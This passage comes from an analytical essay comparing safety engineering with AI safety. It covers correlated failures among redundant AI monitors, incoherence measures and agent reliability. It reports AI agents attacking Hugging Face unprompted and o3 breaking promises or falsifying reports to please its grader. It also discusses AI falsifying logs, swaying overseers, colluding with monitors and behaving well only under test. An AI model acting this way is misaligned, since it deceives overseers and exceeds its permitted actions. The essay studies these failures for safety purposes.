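Most operations methods, including error budgets and post-mortems, work only if the company survives a failure and has another chance to get things right. If a single failure could permanently disempower humanity, the error budget would have to be zero, and nobody could use a post-mortem to prevent the next failure.

This is why Byrnes makes the comparison with the solar probe. Developers can test future AGIs in safe conditions, but the most important question is how an AGI would behave if it really could take over, and a test that gave it that opportunity would not be safe. However many tests it had passed, developers would have to infer its behavior in that situation from different, less dangerous ones.

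A common reply is that there may be no single decisive moment. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect, much as economists date a recession after it has begun. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers can learn from many small failures. But the essay also predicts no "buffer" between the first AI systems that match expert scientists and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes work, so engineers might get more attempts but have less time to learn from each one.

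Byrnes thinks even gradual progress would not help. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it is no use testing one with a tenth of the power and then one with a fifth. The Manhattan Project physicists who worried about this knew enough physics to calculate the answer, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AGI. The analogy is convincing if there are no warning signs of the danger below some threshold. So far there have been warning signs with AI, and OpenAI changed its alert rules after one of them.

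Those warnings came from agents that misbehaved when they had little power. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed would not provide them. Staged rollouts have the same weakness, since they rely on software behaving the same way for the first 1% of users as for everyone else. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, so monitoring in real use can catch what a test misses, and it comes too late only if the first misbehaviour is itself catastrophic.

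The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes something of a middle position. Named after a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, it treats loss of control as a series of breaches that make one another worse. An agent might escape its test environment, for example, after a company has cut the staff who would have noticed. There could still be a point of no return, but people would have several chances to intervene before reaching it, though they might not recognise the early breaches in time. This account seems more realistic than one in which control is lost in a single unprecedented event, and it gives operations engineers a role.

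### Systems that work against their operators

Some engineers object to calling an AI model safe or unsafe. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares a model to a hard disk. A disk has an error rate, but whether it is safe depends on what engineers build with it. A hospital system that kept its patient records on a single disk would be unsafe, however good the disk was. Leveson and Cook would agree that safety is a property of the whole system.

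The comparison works for passive components such as hard disks, which don't edit their own error reports or persuade engineers to leave them connected. *Engineering a Safer World* describes control as a loop in which somebody senses, understands, decides and acts. An AI agent could interfere at each step, for instance by falsifying logs or influencing decision-makers. This would turn a safety problem into a security problem, with an opponent that looks for weak points.

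People who worry about extinction have long preferred to compare AI safety with computer security. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that AI safety calls for a mindset much like the one for computer security, because an AI smarter than its designers may find ways to pursue its aims that they never foresaw. Someone with this mindset assumes that a plan contains a flaw and that something will find it.

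Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this is the wrong starting point. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, observes that a defence that blocks 99% of new cyberattacks may soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The process that trains an AI does not adapt in this way, because it adjusts the model to fit the data and rewards, not to defeat the developers. Pope is therefore in effect asking for reliability rather than security, and he considers a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time to be very close to a solution.

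He also doubts that experience from any older field carries over easily. Developers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, or improve the network by doubling its size. Swapping parts of a rocket or doubling its fuel tanks would probably make it explode. This is a fair warning against analogies in general, and it applies to engineers' analogies as much as to those from computer security.

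The best reply to Pope is that a harmless training process may still produce a harmful AI. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. His critics think that most choices of data and reward will fail to produce an aligned AI, and that developers therefore need a security mindset when making those choices. Pope thinks aligned AI is much easier to achieve.

In 2023 Pope could say that only users, never the model, had tried to break ChatGPT's safeguards, but events since then have weakened that supporting point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any user telling them to. One hacking test does not show that ordinary training produces adversaries, but operators can no longer assume that only outsiders will attack.

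The meaning of the 99% also matters. If 99 out of 100 training runs produce an AI with good values, a company has a 1% chance of deploying a bad one, and every copy of that AI will have the same flaw. If each agent instead behaves well in 99% of its actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will behave badly about ten times. Engineers would protect against these cases differently. Checking each action could help with occasional lapses, but adding more copies of a badly trained model would not protect against its flaw.

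### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often make a dependable system out of imperfect parts by adding backups. Suppose a plant has three shutdown devices, any one of which can stop it in an emergency, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood. The chance becomes

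(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of this, so a fourth device that the same flood would disable makes almost no difference. To keep the result within twice the original one in a million, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why engineers calculate the reliability of safety-critical parts rather than measure it directly. American aviation regulators want such a part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate it in a laboratory. Engineers can instead show that a part fails once in 10,000 uses, add an identical backup, and multiply the two probabilities to get one failure in 100 million. Critics mostly accept that backups help, but doubt that the parts fail independently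 enough to justify the multiplication.

Downer gives the example of a British Airways 747 that flew through volcanic ash in 1982 and lost all four engines, although it could fly fairly safely on one. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a reading of four failed engines as an instrument fault. Downer also describes the 1996 failure of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup computer failed in the same way within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up.

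Copies of one AI model are in much the same position as those two computers. A company might use one agent to write code, a second to review it and a third to watch for suspicious behaviour. If all three run on the same model, an input that misleads the first may well mislead the others. Different instructions and some randomness in their answers will sometimes make them behave differently, but they all share any flaw from training.

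Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or basic architecture, or if both were accurate. A company that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

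In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this on whole programs by repeating a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs the agents produced, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and the team then ran each of those 48 on a million random inputs.

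Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The failures clustered across different agents and languages, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the programmer does little to fix a fault in the instructions that all programmers receive. This gives some support to the safety engineer from the EA Forum, who blamed incomplete requirements for failures in both fields.

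Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while the majority answer from three programs was wrong on 131. In 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios, the majority was never wrong. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that voting is useful in practice.

Their figures also show how much of the theoretical benefit disappeared. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, so the 115 shared failures expected under independence come to about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs and should therefore have failed on only about 0.3 inputs in a million. The actual average was more than 400 times that. Adding the extra programs still improved safety, but an engineer who had multiplied the failure rates would have greatly overestimated by how much.

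Failures with a common cause are also a problem for plans to make AI safe by combining several techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided. If a tenth of the failures had a common cause, all ten would fail together in about 1% of cases.

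Dung and Mai compared seven real safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and companies' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes of failure without measuring how often they occur. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if some are less dependable on their own.

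When a common cause disables several parts of a system, the parts are normally not cooperating with one another. AI agents might also fail together because they cooperate, and a monitor could end up helping the agent it is supposed to watch. In the OpenAI case, most of the agents on the message board joined the attack, far too many to treat as unrelated faults, but hundreds did not. Copies can evidently disagree, so using one agent to check another has some value, but it would be reckless to multiply their failure rates as if they failed independently.

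### Engineers with opposite conclusions

Engineers draw different conclusions about extinction risk from their experience. Bryan Cantrill, a systems engineer who co-founded the server company Oxide, argued in a 2023 talk that fears of extinction from AI are misplaced. While building a new computer, his team ran into faults that the documentation did not explain. He credited the solutions to persistence, curiosity and teamwork more than to intelligence, and concluded that an AI with only intelligence could not engineer complicated things on its own. In his view, stories in which an AI secretly builds a weapon that kills everyone leave out most of the engineering work.

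Cantrill was right that the people who tell these stories tend to skip the debugging, but his argument depends on what AI cannot do, and that has changed quickly. The agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment wrote complete programs from a specification, although this is much easier than getting unfamiliar hardware to work. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, persistence and teamwork no longer clearly distinguish engineers from machines. Physical work is still a better obstacle, but an AI could pay or persuade people to do some of it.

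The former ExxonMobil engineer at MIRI reaches the opposite conclusion using a risk matrix, a standard tool that sorts dangers by likelihood and severity. In a well-run refinery, companies routinely accept at most a very roughly 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. For AI, the engineer uses a 5–10% chance of human extinction, taken from a 2023 survey of AI experts, and says that any mature industry faced with that risk would stop work at once.

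The engineer also mentions Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would have quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The essay very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk ten- to a hundredfold, and that huge investment in alignment research would reduce it another tenfold. Together, these would at best reduce a 5% risk to 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

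If the survey is even roughly right, this shows how far AI is from the standards of other industries. But the matrix can't be used to check the survey. A refinery's estimates draw on decades of records about valves and pumps, while the 5–10% comes from asking people what they think. The engineer acknowledges this and writes that traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. Cantrill's experience likewise helps in judging how hard it is to build things, but not in predicting a future AI's goals. Inviting more engineers into the debate would improve the discussion of how systems fail, but it would not settle how likely extinction is.

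### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject what they call the Engineering Conception, the view that AI safety is a kind of safety engineering. On this view, work belongs to AI safety only to the extent that it uses engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not object to applying lessons from engineering to AI safety.

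They prefer what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They judge each conception by whether it explains what unites existing research and whether it would help reduce harm. The Engineering Conception would leave out proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power, although that philosophical work helped found the field. If governments adopted this conception, they might consult only engineers.

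The point about existing research is persuasive, because nobody could have derived the argument for power-seeking from a table of component failures. The point about reducing harm is less persuasive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the Engineering Conception with an ideal community that ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and any other rule would do worse by that standard. Real funders can't observe expected harm directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and a method's record in aviation or cloud computing is fairly good evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also write that harms from autonomous AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, but this overlooks the resemblance between specification gaming and incomplete requirements.

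Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite thirteen works, the earliest from 1995, that connect AI safety with safety engineering, so Achiam's phrase "wholesale rejection" was an exaggeration, at least for academics. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI brought nearly 200 people to Seoul. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, describes AI safety practitioners from AI labs, universities, governments and safety organisations trying to make their field more like an engineering discipline.

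Operations engineers would be more welcome under the Safety Conception than under either the Engineering Conception or a definition based on catastrophe, because policymakers would listen to anyone who knows how to prevent harm from AI, whatever their profession. But the Safety Conception defines the field by its research projects. An engineer's study of why an agent deleted a database would therefore count as AI safety, but removing the agent's permission to delete it would not.

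## What experiments show about how AI systems fail

Operations engineers mostly expect automation to fail by accident, in ways that a retry may well fix. Alignment researchers worry more about an AI that fails the same way every time because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. This difference affects the choice of defence, because retrying a task or taking a vote among copies of the AI helps only against scattered mistakes. Experiments have found both kinds of failure in AI models, though researchers disagree about what some of the measurements mean.

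### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind dominates. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The team defined incoherence as variance divided by error, a number between 0 and 1.

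Suppose two machines are each meant to pour 100 ml of medicine. The first always pours 110 ml, and the second pours 90 ml half the time and 110 ml the other half. Both are off by 10 ml every time, so both have a mean squared error of 100. Incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance. The first machine has a bias of 10 and a variance of 0, so its incoherence is 0 / 100 = 0. The second pours 100 ml on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 100 and an incoherence of 1. Mixing many doses from the second machine and dividing them equally would bring each one close to 100 ml, but doing the same with the first would still give doses of 110 ml.

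Hägele and colleagues link high bias to the classic fear of a misaligned AI and high variance to industrial accidents. In their example of such an accident, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

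The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have produced this pattern. To check, the team split each question's answers into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

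This doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers. When the team used the models' settings to make them think longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that is unsure of the answer may both reason at length and guess. An operations engineer could still use an unusually long run as a warning sign.

Researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as a payment it has already sent.

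The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

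These findings are now fairly old, because the team did the research in summer 2025. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models it tested, and none of the tests resembled the long runs with many agents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Objections to the measure

*The Hot Mess of AI* soon drew criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) accepted that incoherence rises with task length but thought the abstract emphasised the less typical results on model size. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, for example, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest group.

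Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, later found a more basic problem with the measure. They showed that, for multiple-choice questions, incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine, the one answer that differs is also the only wrong one, so its incoherence is 1/1 = 1, the worst possible score. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once scores better, at 1/8 = 0.125.

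Measuring incoherence as a share of errors can make a better model look worse. A small model might always give the same wrong answer to 40 questions and get 20 others right 80% of the time. On an average pass it would make 40 + 4 = 44 errors, only four of which depart from its usual answer, so its incoherence would be 4/44, or about 9%. A larger model might always answer the 40 questions correctly and get the other 20 right 90% of the time. It would average two errors, both departures from its usual answer, so its incoherence would be 100%, even though it changes its answer half as often as the small model.

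Graham and colleagues checked whether this mattered in practice by applying four other measures to Hägele and colleagues' data. One measure was how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, so the claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions looks doubtful.

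This objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning. If the shorter and longer halves are equally accurate, they contain about the same number of wrong answers, so a higher score for the longer half means that more answers departed from the usual one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models, because for many questions a long argument can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can. The published experiments can't rule this out.

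The hardest question is how these results relate to misaligned goals. RobertM points out that a model may show bias because it lacks ability. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistently wrong, but it isn't pursuing a goal. Variance can mislead too. One commenter observed that the best players of some games choose their moves at random, so they would look incoherent.

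Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which the measure would classify as bias. He is right if the test catches the AI misbehaving. If the AI behaves well during tests and waits for a better opportunity, the test would record only its unintended mistakes. These may well be scattered, so the measure would make a dangerous system look erratic but harmless.

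One author agreed with critics that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and the authors revised their blog post. Sohl-Dickstein still expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. That is reasonable in general, but multiple-choice science questions are a weak basis for predicting how an AI would behave if it had a chance to take power.

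Graham and colleagues also devised a test for contradictions rather than errors. They asked 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 clear questions, such as whether it's all right to drive home after four beers, 20 times each. Another AI model then sorted the answers into positions that no one person could sincerely hold at the same time. The mainstream models rarely contradicted themselves, averaging the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that left little room for honest disagreement.

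Models that researchers had trained to misbehave did much worse. Alignment researchers study such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI. One had learned to write insecure code, and when Graham and colleagues asked it who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. Two of the most erratic models had also become noticeably worse at school mathematics, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage. Either way, such models seem poor examples of an AI that steadily pursues a bad goal.

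### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of consistent failure. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

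The team therefore had to make the grader and the developers disagree. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted each type of quotation mark. If each copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

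The documents had to mention both parties, because when they described only one party's preference in earlier trials, models often inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing. The team also tested the finished method on models it had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but it struggled with the model trained to please users.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

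Quotation marks are a harmless subject, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
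| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, since it already acted as if that were true. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

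These results show that training can produce a consistent preference that developers did not intend. They don't show that the model makes long-term plans or seeks power. They come from one training run of a model that is now old, and mostly from short programming tasks. The team tested versions of o3 that had no safety training, and such training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues worry that it may only teach such a model what graders want to see.

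The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this picture quite well. Most of them were trying to find out how an automated scorer worked, and no invented documents had prompted them to care about it.

The honesty test also exposes another weakness in the measure of incoherence. Count a broken promise as an error of 1 and a kept promise as 0. If a model breaks its promise in a share *f* of its runs, its mean squared error is *f*, its bias² is *f*² and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*). Its incoherence is therefore

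*f*(1 − *f*) / *f* = 1 − *f*.

The late version of o3 would have an incoherence score of 0.13 when it broke 87% of its promises and 0.91 when it broke 9%, although it was siding with the grader in both cases. These scores treat all the runs as repeats of a single task, but the general point holds. Almost any rare misbehaviour looks erratic by this measure, even if the model has the same motive every time. An AI that betrayed its users once in a thousand runs, always for the same reason, would score 0.999.

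The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed the training goal matched what people wanted, and found that models often missed that goal erratically. Højmark and colleagues created a conflict between the grader and the developers, and found that a heavily trained model fairly reliably chose the grader. Hägele and colleagues also recommend more research on badly chosen training goals, because they expect bias from that source to remain as models become more capable.

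### How a trait can spread without a reward

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward o3 for caring about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how training can strengthen a habit that earns no reward itself, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level from one generation to the next:

change in trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

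Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts at a task. Those attempts earn 0.7 points on average and the rest earn 0.5, perhaps because thinking about the grader helps the model notice what the task requires. The average reward is 0.54, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that think about the grader rises by 0.032 / 0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26%, even if the grader never rewards those thoughts directly.

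*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a toy experiment in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. The equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in no attempts could not spread.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related mathematical framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward helps in nearly every environment, whereas a trick for passing one programming test is useless in a different kind of task.

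Engineers test software under varied conditions so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one environment. If this is correct, applying the same approach to AI training could backfire. Varied training may remove such quirks from a model but leave it with a more general habit of pleasing whoever is scoring it. This is still a prediction, and the o3 results can't be used to test it because they come from a single training run.

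### Reliability and accuracy

Newer models still behave erratically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton team surveyed practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and used the findings to develop twelve reliability metrics in four groups.

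| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faults in tools, changes in data formats, rewording of instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining them |
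| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Obeying limits, severity of violations |

The researchers tested AI agents on 165 general tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, plus 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, rearranged data and made tools fail at random.

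One measure of whether an agent gets the same outcome each time is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on a task, averaged over all tasks. A success rate of 50% is as unpredictable as a coin toss and scores 0. At 80%, the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and at 99% it is (1.98 − 1)² ≈ 0.96. By this formula, an agent that succeeds four times out of five is closer to a coin toss than to one that gets the same outcome every time, though its success rate might sound fairly reliable.

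An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, because the formula measures repeatability, not success. Five attempts is also a small sample. A fair coin often lands the same way four or five times in five tosses, so an agent with equal odds of success and failure on each attempt would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in this calculation after readers found it in an earlier version.

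The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months of model releases, it rose much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Agents could often solve a task once but not every time, and some still did worse when the team reworded a request. They handled broken tools well. Newer models were much better at judging how confident to be overall, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

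Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from success. In the usual engineering sense, an agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 80% has become more reliable. Under their definition, if a new model succeeds half the time on a task its predecessor always failed, outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, though most users would welcome the change.

That quirk can explain only part of the result, since outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the overall score. Another reason is that most models already did nearly as well as possible with broken tools and rearranged data, which left little room for improvement. The study is good evidence that agents remained erratic up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence that they have barely become more dependable.

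Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage in the remaining 1%. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Recognising likely failures is useful because it lets people know which results to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit medical records in 750 cases and measured how much human review each would need to reach a target of 76% correct. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach the target, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per thousand patients, even though it looks slightly better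 on a leaderboard.

### When small errors add up

Practitioners had their own reason to doubt that agents could complete long tasks. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and every step must succeed, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, that chance is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty.

Utkarsh Kanwat, a systems engineer, used this calculation in July 2025 to argue against the hype about autonomous agents. In a summary reproduced in Conffab's *Why I'm Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)* (2025), Kanwat reports having built more than twelve agent systems and calls the hype "mathematically impossible". According to TechSpot's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Kanwat wanted at least 99.9% reliability for live systems and noted that even 99% reliability per step gives only about 82% over twenty steps.

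Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the practitioners' worry. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him comparing a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest. If these figures are taken literally, the chance of completing all 5,000 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion trillion.

People regularly complete projects with thousands of steps, despite making mistakes in well over 1% of them, because they notice and fix many of those mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 5% of its steps, but tests catch nine out of ten errors and the agent fixes them, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing twenty steps then rises from 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% to 0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%.

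Kanwat knew this and, according to TechSpot, built an agent that splits work into three to five steps that can be checked separately, with points for rollback and human approval. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 also kept their agents to a few steps. But Kanwat was wrong to treat the calculation as a fixed limit and to say that it was not a problem of "model capability". Both the success rate per step and an agent's skill at finding its own errors depend on capability.

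### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Counting steps is awkward because agents divide work differently. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the length of the task instead. METR had estimated how long people need for various tasks, and then the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. Ord suggested that agents might face a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work, so that success decays like a radioactive substance. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

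2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a horizon of ten hours, the agent would complete a twenty-hour task 25% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks no longer than

10 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.145 hours,

or about nine minutes. An agent that can sometimes finish more than a day's work might therefore be dependable only for jobs that take a person less time than a coffee break.

Later work has not settled whether the risk is constant. Hamilton compares the problem to cancer in blue whales, which have vastly more cells than people but do not get proportionally more cancer, because they have evolved better ways to correct errors. Agents might similarly become better at correcting errors during long tasks. Different curves fit METR's data about equally well in the middle range but diverge sharply at the extremes, where there are very few measurements.

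An agent whose risk of failure falls as a task goes on is not necessarily more dependable on short tasks. Suppose the 50% horizon is still ten hours, but the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 2^(−(*t*/10)^0.7), so that the agent is most likely to fail early on. Its success rate on a forty-hour task rises from 6% under Ord's model to 16%, but its 99% horizon shrinks from nine minutes to less than a minute and a half. The nine-minute figure is therefore useful as a warning that an agent may succeed almost always only on tasks much shorter than those it usually completes, but nobody has confirmed it by measurement.

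### How the 2025 prediction turned out

Reliability engineers took Kanwat's argument seriously. In *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, a talk at the European SREcon, Murphy (2025) listed the "Kanwat objection" among several possible limits on an AI that could do a reliability engineer's whole job. Murphy, a co-editor of Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, also gave reasons to expect such an AI, including recent results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In his slides, he quoted warnings about catastrophe from Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton and wrote that utopian and dystopian futures all seemed possible. At least one prominent practitioner was therefore thinking about the wider debate.

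The objection's prediction that agents could not complete long tasks has proved wrong. METR's task-length estimates for the best agents reached roughly two and a half to five hours by about the end of 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months. In 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 200 steps and an agent completes it half the time, its success rate per step must be about 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 99.7%, counting repaired errors as successes. At the 95% that Kanwat called optimistic, it would finish about once in 29,000 attempts.

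The narrower claim, that agents are not dependable enough to run alone in live systems, has held up better. Kanwat's standard was 99.9%. In the medical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, two leading models reached 76% only when people reviewed at least 29% of cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that, even in models from 2026, an agent's first success at a task was a poor predictor of whether its next attempt would succeed. But neither study tested the newest models, and both used particular kinds of task, so they don't show what the best agents could do with good automatic checks.

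Nor is an unreliable agent necessarily a safe one. A bank needs nearly every payment to go through correctly, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Real agents share weaknesses, so their attempts would not be fully independent, and the figure could be much lower. But agents can learn from one another's failures, as those on OpenAI's message board did, which would raise the figure. Compounding errors protect people only when a failed attempt leaves the agents worse off or gives somebody time to stop the next one.

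## Trials of safety engineering methods on frontier AI

Safety engineers have several established ways to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt, and in the past few years people have begun trying them on the most capable AI systems. Academics and safety specialists have run most of these trials, and most have been on paper. Operations engineers at Google have used one of the methods widely on the company's own services but not, as far as is known, on a frontier model.

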